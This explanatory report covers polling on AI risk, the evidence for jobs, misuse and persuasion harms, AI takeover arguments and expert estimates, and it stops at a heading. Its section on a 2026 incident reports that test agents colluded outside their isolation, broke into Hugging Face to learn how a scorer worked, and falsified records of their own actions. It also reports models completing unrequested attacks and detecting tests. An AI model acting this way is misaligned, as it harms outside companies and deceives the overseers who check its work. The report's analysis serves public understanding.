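| Flag worries from a list of 20 AI harms | 27% worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation | The Decoder |
| Choose the greater concern | 33% autonomous AI agents harming humanity, 52% humans using AI to harm it | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Rate their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
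| Say whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it was likely | The Argument |
| Rate the risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |

The question about top issues is the closest recent equivalent to an unprompted question about what worries people. It produces the lowest figure for AI because respondents weigh AI against every other political issue.

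Ranking has the same effect on answers about extinction. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, and about 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In a YouGov poll the same year, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Both results can be true, because 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, and someone who fears both but can give only one answer will often choose nuclear weapons. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed up to three answers to a similar question. The most common answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

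Small differences in wording also matter. Quinnipiac asked about AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", and a person can be concerned about that while thinking it improbable. In March 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology will cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with Quinnipiac's 73%. Because AI is a technology, YouGov's figure should have been at least as high if wording and timing made no difference. The September warnings may explain part of the gap.

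Some survey questions contain a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects governments to require safeguards could still give that answer.

None of the six questions in the table asked for a numerical probability. Public First offered descriptions such as "moderate risk", which could mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another. Some of the 17% who chose "almost certainly" were probably expressing dislike or distrust of AI rather than making a forecast, and a poll with fixed answers can't separate them from people who really expect to die.

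### Is there "public anxiety about takeover"?

In polls, most Americans say AI worries them, and a majority express concern about human survival when a pollster raises it. The polls don't show that takeover is people's main fear, so "public anxiety about takeover" is a misleading summary.

Questions about survival don't specifically measure fear of takeover, because either extinction or takeover could happen without the other. Some of the 63% who told Public First that the risk of destruction was at least moderate may have been thinking of an AI-assisted war. When Quinnipiac separated misuse from AI acting on its own, misuse came well ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse.

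"Anxiety" may also be too strong a word. YouGov's *AI* (2026) let 1,099 adults choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%).

The best evidence that the public fears an AI takeover comes from questions about control. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Officials should notice that demand, but people can think a goal is vital without expecting it to fail. For example, nearly everyone would say it is very important for the government to keep bridges standing, though few people are afraid to drive over them.

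### Why such a common worry ranks so low

In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters called extinction from AI likely but didn't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who called it likely and did put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Among all voters, 6% put AI in their top two. Rounding makes these small numbers rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had little to do with making it a political priority.

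An issue's salience, or how high it ranks among the problems people think most important, depends on more than how bad the outcome would be. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. Answers about work fit his explanation. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned it might make their own job obsolete.

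Another reason may be that voters who feel powerless over AI see little point in choosing candidates by their plans for it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everybody, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Polls may also miss some of the worry about AI, since a person who fears that a machine will replace her may name jobs as her top issue.

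Opinion about data centres shows how quickly attitudes can harden when the issue becomes local. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49% to 61%, while the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed. Most respondents took part in both surveys, and comparing each person's two answers showed a similar shift, so the rise did not come from questioning different people.

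The 6% figure also predates the warnings of September 2026, and AI's rank among voters' issues may since have risen.

### How the alternatives change policy answers

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between banning data centres in their area and allowing them with no AI-specific rules. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative to the identically worded ban was data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to allow them.

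Support for a ban depended on the alternative offered, so neither 57% nor 38% is its true level. Some voters who chose the ban in the first pairing were presumably objecting to the lack of rules, and they switched when they were offered the data centre with rules. It isn't clear which rules persuaded them, because the package combined safety and security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. Quinnipiac's respondents who opposed an AI data centre in their community mostly cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), but nothing in the AI Policy Institute's package would have lowered electricity bills. Some voters may have switched simply because the package reassured them that someone was in charge.

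The institute found an even larger difference on AI itself. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose a ban over mandatory safety standards. Regulation did well in both comparisons, which supports the institute's conclusion that voters want rules, although the sample came from online panels that people choose to join.

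Polls about slowing AI down also vary with the options they offer. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A politician could cite the first poll as evidence that almost half the country wants a pause, or the second as evidence that fewer than a third want development to stop.

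Proposals tend to get the most support when the question mentions no trade-offs. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the Institute didn't specify how the switch would work or what trade-offs it would involve. Quinnipiac's 86% support for independent safety standards is more informative, because its question specified that the standards would apply "even if it slows down AI development".

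### Who worries more

Women worry about AI more than men do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it, and the AI Policy Institute found a similar gap.

Democrats worry more than Republicans, and the difference on extinction seems to be new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. That month, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Party matters less for the most extreme answer and for some policies. Among both Trump voters and voters on the left, 17% told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Support for the off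 switch was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

The evidence on age conflicts. Two polls from June 2026 both compared concern with excitement:

| Poll | Youngest group more concerned | Oldest group (65+) more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, for Pew | 55% (ages 18–29) | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | 41% (ages 18–34) | 73% |

The institute surveyed only likely voters, with perhaps 200 to 400 people in each age group, so its 32-point gap deserves less weight than Pew's much smaller one. The age pattern reverses on Annenberg's question about the country's future, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting a negative impact, compared with 30% of those over 65. Older people may be as uneasy about AI in daily life as younger people but have less to lose at work.

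People who use AI often are usually less worried about it. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day feared job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Experience may reassure people, but worried people may also avoid AI, and these surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations. The pattern may not hold for fear of extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it.

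Even taken together, demographic traits predict worry about AI poorly. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, measured 16 concerns about AI and found that these traits explained only 8% of the differences between people. An official can therefore expect a wide range of views among young Democrats and among older Republicans.

### What has changed since 2022

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Pew has one of the longer series, in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed within two points of that since. Although the total was steady, between 2024 and 2026 the share rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

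In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, which asked about daily life, that share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

Fear for jobs has risen more consistently. All three pollsters found more people expecting AI to reduce employment. The share rose from 64% to 71% in the two years to Pew's 2026 poll, from 56% to 70% in one year in Quinnipiac's polling, and from 73% to 79% in Gallup's.

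The warnings of September 2026 did not obviously change how Americans expected AI to affect their own lives. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 53% expected more harm than good, about the same as in March. Quinnipiac's March release has no comparable result on human survival, so we can't tell from the 73% whether that fear had grown. Concern may have grown in Britain, where YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported an increase after a week of such warnings.

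### Canada and Europe

Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reported that between 55% and 65% of people in each of these countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. An average of 12% across the six countries thought destruction almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%.

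These are all rich Western countries, and people answered within days of prominent warnings. Public First did not poll any Asian country, so its results don't show what people in China, India or Japan think.

### Whom people trust

Few Americans trust the companies that build AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. When Gallup asked about businesses in general, 27% trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%.

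Governments do only slightly better. Anthropic asked whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Share who trust it to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

In the same survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Annenberg found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can want rules from an institution they distrust if they trust the companies even less, or if they see no other body with the power to make rules.

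In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either major party had an advantage on the issue. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar finding from an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March.

All of these questions are about who should make decisions or who is handling AI well, so they don't show whether people would believe a government's warning about AI.

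## How strong the evidence is for each risk

Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment, but researchers who study payrolls have not found a general loss of jobs. Far fewer people list a rogue AI among their worries. The evidence on that risk consists of a few incidents and tests, an argument about systems that don't exist yet, and estimates from experts who disagree widely.

### Jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found the 19% gap for young workers, also looked at other workers. In their main sample, which covers 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. Employment in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have not fallen behind other experienced workers.

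Other researchers have also found no widespread displacement. Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of Danish workers to official records, found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied. These results are compatible with the 19% gap because workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so firms could hire far fewer of them while total employment kept growing.

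The dispute is mainly about whether AI explains the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked, which weakens that explanation. Exposed occupations may also have been losing only what they had gained during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that these occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it.

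SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the gap. Nobody knows how much of the gap AI caused, or whether it will affect older workers later. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the field as still in its "first inning".

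### Misuse: cyberattacks and biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI, but they could not tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. The damage AI has added is harder to estimate, because outsiders can't check claims such as Burnham's about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

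Tests show more clearly what the models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed its apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In May 2026 it found that newer models were improving faster than its earlier trend implied. These results are good evidence of ability, but attackers also need access to a capable model with its safeguards removed, and their targets can use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses first.

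For biological weapons, the most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that model the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Roughly four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with roughly five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

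So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is poor evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

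### Deception, persuasion and harm to young users

Fraud with deepfakes is well documented. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate his colleagues on a video call. Police and companies have reported similar cases, but victims often keep quiet, so nobody has a reliable total.

Evidence on persuasion comes mostly from experiments. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, found that techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is strong evidence about what happens once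 someone is talking to a chatbot. To swing an election, a campaign would first have to get millions of voters to talk to one, and researchers have not shown that any campaign has done so.

The evidence of harm to children comes mainly from individual cases. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, and the company denies that ChatGPT caused it. Lawyers in such cases can produce the full conversations, which show what a chatbot wrote to a vulnerable child.

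Researchers can't tell from conversations alone how often chatbots make users' distress worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure includes adults, and some of those users would have been in distress anyway. A chatbot may have talked some of them out of suicide. To estimate the net effect on children, researchers would need to compare similar children with and without access to chatbots over time.

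### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with their task.

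These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They had found a shortcut to the answers but believed the automated scorer would check how they got them, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". More than 90%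 of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly took part.

In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR also found clear signs that agents had falsified records of their own actions. All the falsification it saw was small-scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

The incident shows that AI agents can exceed their authorisation after recognising that they are doing so, cooperate in their hundreds, and harm a real company. It also shows that a leading AI developer failed to contain them. The Next Web's September 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, describes related behaviour in a simulation. The AI Security Institute found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside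 its task in 29.2% of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

The attack is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and METR doesn't attribute the attack to any goal of gaining lasting power. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, five days after the message board appeared. The incident counts as a loss of control under the European Union's broad definition, but not under the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*.

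The investigation's scope also limits the conclusions it supports. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the message board were a small minority, though many of the rest may never have come across the board. The investigators had so much material that they used AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read most of it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

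People who agree on these facts still disagree about how much they matter. A sceptic can point out that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack things, gave some of them a broken test, and has since learned what to fix. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, went further in September, saying he saw "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

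Bengio and colleagues finished their report months before the incident. They concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control in their strict sense, but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The incident fits both conclusions, because the agents worked autonomously for days but did not permanently escape human control. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Good test results are less reassuring if a model behaves better when it detects a test.

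### The argument for takeover, and objections to it

People who fear an AI takeover argue in roughly five steps about systems more capable than today's, rather than relying on any one incident. A sceptic can accept some of the steps and reject others.

The argument starts with the claim that developers will build AI systems that outperform people at planning, research, hacking and persuasion. Some expect this to happen quickly because AI already helps to build AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the best evidence for such acceleration. Anthropic researchers estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, though the paper cautions that this is probably an overestimate. In another Anthropic assessment, the model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

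Sceptics answer that AI can help with research without setting off runaway self-improvement. Some experimental systems can already rewrite parts of their own code, including parts that make them better at further rewriting, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that this does not demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". Researchers may also need new ideas. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 52% thought that reaching human-level general AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the same small poll, 22% thought such AI already existed, so the researchers may have defined it differently.

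The next step in the argument is that these systems will pursue goals over long periods. Many experts expect AI to remain a tool with no goals of its own. Believers reply that having a goal doesn't require desires or consciousness. A chess program has the goal of winning only in the sense that its moves tend to lead to a win. Companies are building agents that work towards an outcome for days, because customers will pay for them. The Hugging Face agents kept working towards a passing score, but that goal came from the task OpenAI gave them. It's less clear that an AI system would keep a goal of its own from one task to the next.

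The next claim is that some of these goals will differ from what people intended. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and they can't tell from the trained system what goals it has learned. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this point, which is that engineers "grow" such systems without being able to inspect their plans. The main objection is that developers find faults and correct them. Most people find that chatbots do roughly what they ask, and newer models have tended to do this better. Those who accept the claim answer that developers can correct only the faults they can see, and that a capable enough system might behave well until it was no longer being tested. The July incident gives both sides some support, because agents that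 OpenAI had trained to score well tried to cheat the scorer but described what they were doing in text that people could read.

Fourth, almost any goal would give a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The usual objection is that this reasoning applies to a machine that pursues one goal without limit, while a real system might have modest goals and stop when it has done enough. Animals fear death because evolution shaped them to, but an AI system may have had no similar pressure. The evidence from July is mixed. The agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to, as the theory predicts. But some crashed their own runs, or ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, to gather information for the rest. An agent that valued its own survival above everything else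 would not have done that, although the group did benefit.

The last step in the argument is that people fail to stop such a system. Sceptics find this step the least believable, because people control the chips and electricity AI runs on, and defenders will have powerful AI too. Believers think a system that expected people to switch it off would avoid giving them a reason until it was too late. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that such a system could cause chaos "just by talking to people", and could also design viruses. In July people did stop the agents, but only after the agents had broken into another company.

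Two people who disagree only moderately about each of these five steps can still be very far apart on the conclusion. If one person gives each step a 60% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 8% (0.6 to the fifth power). If the other gives each step 90%, the result is 59%. The method is also biased because it counts only one route to takeover, and people can also lose control gradually by handing over too many decisions.

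### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. It asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

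The mean is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high figures. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. So "experts say 10%" is true of the median expert, but it leaves out that many experts think the danger is negligible and many others put it above one in six.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 edition. The median has since doubled to 10%, but this is weak evidence that expert fear has doubled, because the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and when many answers are 5% or 10%, a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. Wording made as much difference in 2023 as the passage of time did afterwards, since the median was already 10% when AI Impacts asked specifically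 about humans being unable to control advanced AI. That question covered fewer routes to disaster than the general one, so its median should have been lower, if anything.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 question itself promoted the idea of an AI apocalypse. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned three versions of the question, and that each had a median answer of 5% or 10%. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it doesn't show that AI researchers can forecast catastrophes, which is a different skill from building AI. Their forecasts of progress are also unstable. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 2098.

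Although the survey is new, researchers answered it in December 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and 10% of recipients replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed those it had invited by mistake. It invited people who had published at six academic venues, and suspects this left out many researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

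More of these researchers worried about misinformation than about a powerful AI with badly set goals. When asked about the next 30 years, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information such as deepfakes easier to spread, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. When a different team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Like the public, experts are far more likely to express this fear when asked about it than to bring it up themselves.

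Other panels have produced numbers that look comparable but are about different events:

| Panel | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 10% |
| Tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute | Extinction caused by AI this century | About 3% |
| Experts in a later survey by the same institute | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI, by 2100, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | Median 10% |
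| 272 experts in a study led by MIT researchers, 2025 | Catastrophe by 2030, for each of 24 AI risks | Above 10% for 18 of them |

The tournament figure comes from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and the conditional figure comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The last row, which sounds the most alarming, uses a broad definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts anything that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a series of cyberattacks that killed no one could qualify. The experts in that study also disagreed about what to worry about most. Only 27% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns.

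Some experts decline to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A median estimate would leave out the third group. Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

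*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent people may be unable to control.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 27% |
| It is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
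| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone can think that others exaggerate the danger and still want researchers to work on it.

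Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the least worried experts knew least about such concepts. He concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with its basic concepts. This may be right, but the survey can't show that learning these concepts makes experts worry, because experts who already worry have more reason to read about them than those who find the argument unconvincing. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of these came through a single fellowship programme. All respondents answered before the Hugging Face incident, which might have changed some minds about whether AI systems will remain tools.

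### Where "near-term" and "realistic" part company

Near-term risks aren't always better supported by evidence than risks involving loss of control, though people often assume they are. A novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help is a near-term risk, but the one randomised trial found no significant benefit from AI. AI could also cause mass unemployment soon, but payroll data show no sign of it yet. Meanwhile, hundreds of AI agents have already ignored the limits of their task and attacked a company, which many people would have called science fiction a few years ago.

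Takeover remains different from all of these, because nobody has observed it and no experiment can test the whole argument.

| Risk | Observed harm | Quality of evidence | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations | 19% gap with their peers | Large payroll dataset; cause not established | Moderate on the gap, low on AI's role |
| Job losses across the economy | None found so far | Several datasets for the present; little for the future | Fairly high on the present, low on the future |
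| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes, but AI's share of the damage is unclear | Good on what models can do, weaker on harm | High that it is serious, low on whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological attack by a novice using AI | None publicly known | One randomised trial, with older models | Widespread concern, little agreement on likelihood |
| Deepfakes and AI persuasion | Fraud and harm to individual victims | Good on single cases and in experiments, poor on elections | High concern among AI researchers |
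| Chatbot harm to minors | Deaths that families attribute to chatbots | Detailed cases; no reliable rate | Unclear; causation is disputed |
| Temporary loss of control | Break-in at Hugging Face | One well-documented incident; frequency unknown | High on what happened, low on what it implies |
| AI takeover | None | Theoretical argument, indirect tests and expert opinion | Very low; estimates range from almost zero to near certainty |

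## Whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms

No experiment can settle whether AI takeover is likely, so much of the public argument has been about whether talking about it does harm. According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to existential risk from AI makes people less concerned about AI's present harms, or less likely to act on them. If so, an official who warns about extinction may make it harder to deal with fraud or discrimination, even if the warning is accurate.

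### The claim and its three versions

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Huw Price, 2024) quotes its claim that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also argued that doomsday stories fuel a race between nations and let a few technology executives dominate the discussion of AI risk.

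In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, and Emily Bender, who co-wrote DAIR's reply to the pause letter, listed present harms from AI: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused company laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that steers regulators towards "imaginary scenarios", and dismissed the voluntary promises that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023 as toothless. Bender made a similar argument in May 2026, telling the BBC that AI companies were diverting attention from environmental destruction and labour exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

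The argument that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms is strongest when it doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. Newspapers have limited space, foundations limited money and legislators limited time. The people who warn about extinction include the heads of rich companies, who can get a meeting with a president, while a man arrested because of a faulty face match probably can't. A rule about future superintelligence costs a company little today, but a rule about biased hiring software could lose it customers. Companies therefore have a reason to talk about the future, and politicians who do the same can look active on AI without confronting anyone.

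Critics tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms, which an experiment can test. The second is that talk of extinction takes up news space. Academic ethicists make this claim in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* when they complain that technology leaders monopolise the global discussion. Researchers would need to count articles over time to test it. The third claim, which Hanna and Bender care about most, is that talk of extinction diverts money and lawmaking. Only budgets and legislative records can show whether it does.

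### The experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, who registered the distraction hypothesis in advance. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Each study compared readers of existential, immediate-harm or positive headlines with a control group that read no headlines.

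The table shows the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for the existential headlines. The p-values are corrected for the number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
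| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, the estimates for those harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, and the only one that clearly survives correction comes from Study 1, where people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps a frightening story about a technology makes people warier of it in general. Study 3 gave only weak support for this increase, so it may not be real.

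The article gives no separate estimates of how the headlines changed the perceived likelihood or impact of existential harm. The finding that the headlines raised concern about catastrophe therefore rests on the capability question, which the researchers suspected conflated likelihood and impact.

### The estimate that doesn't fit

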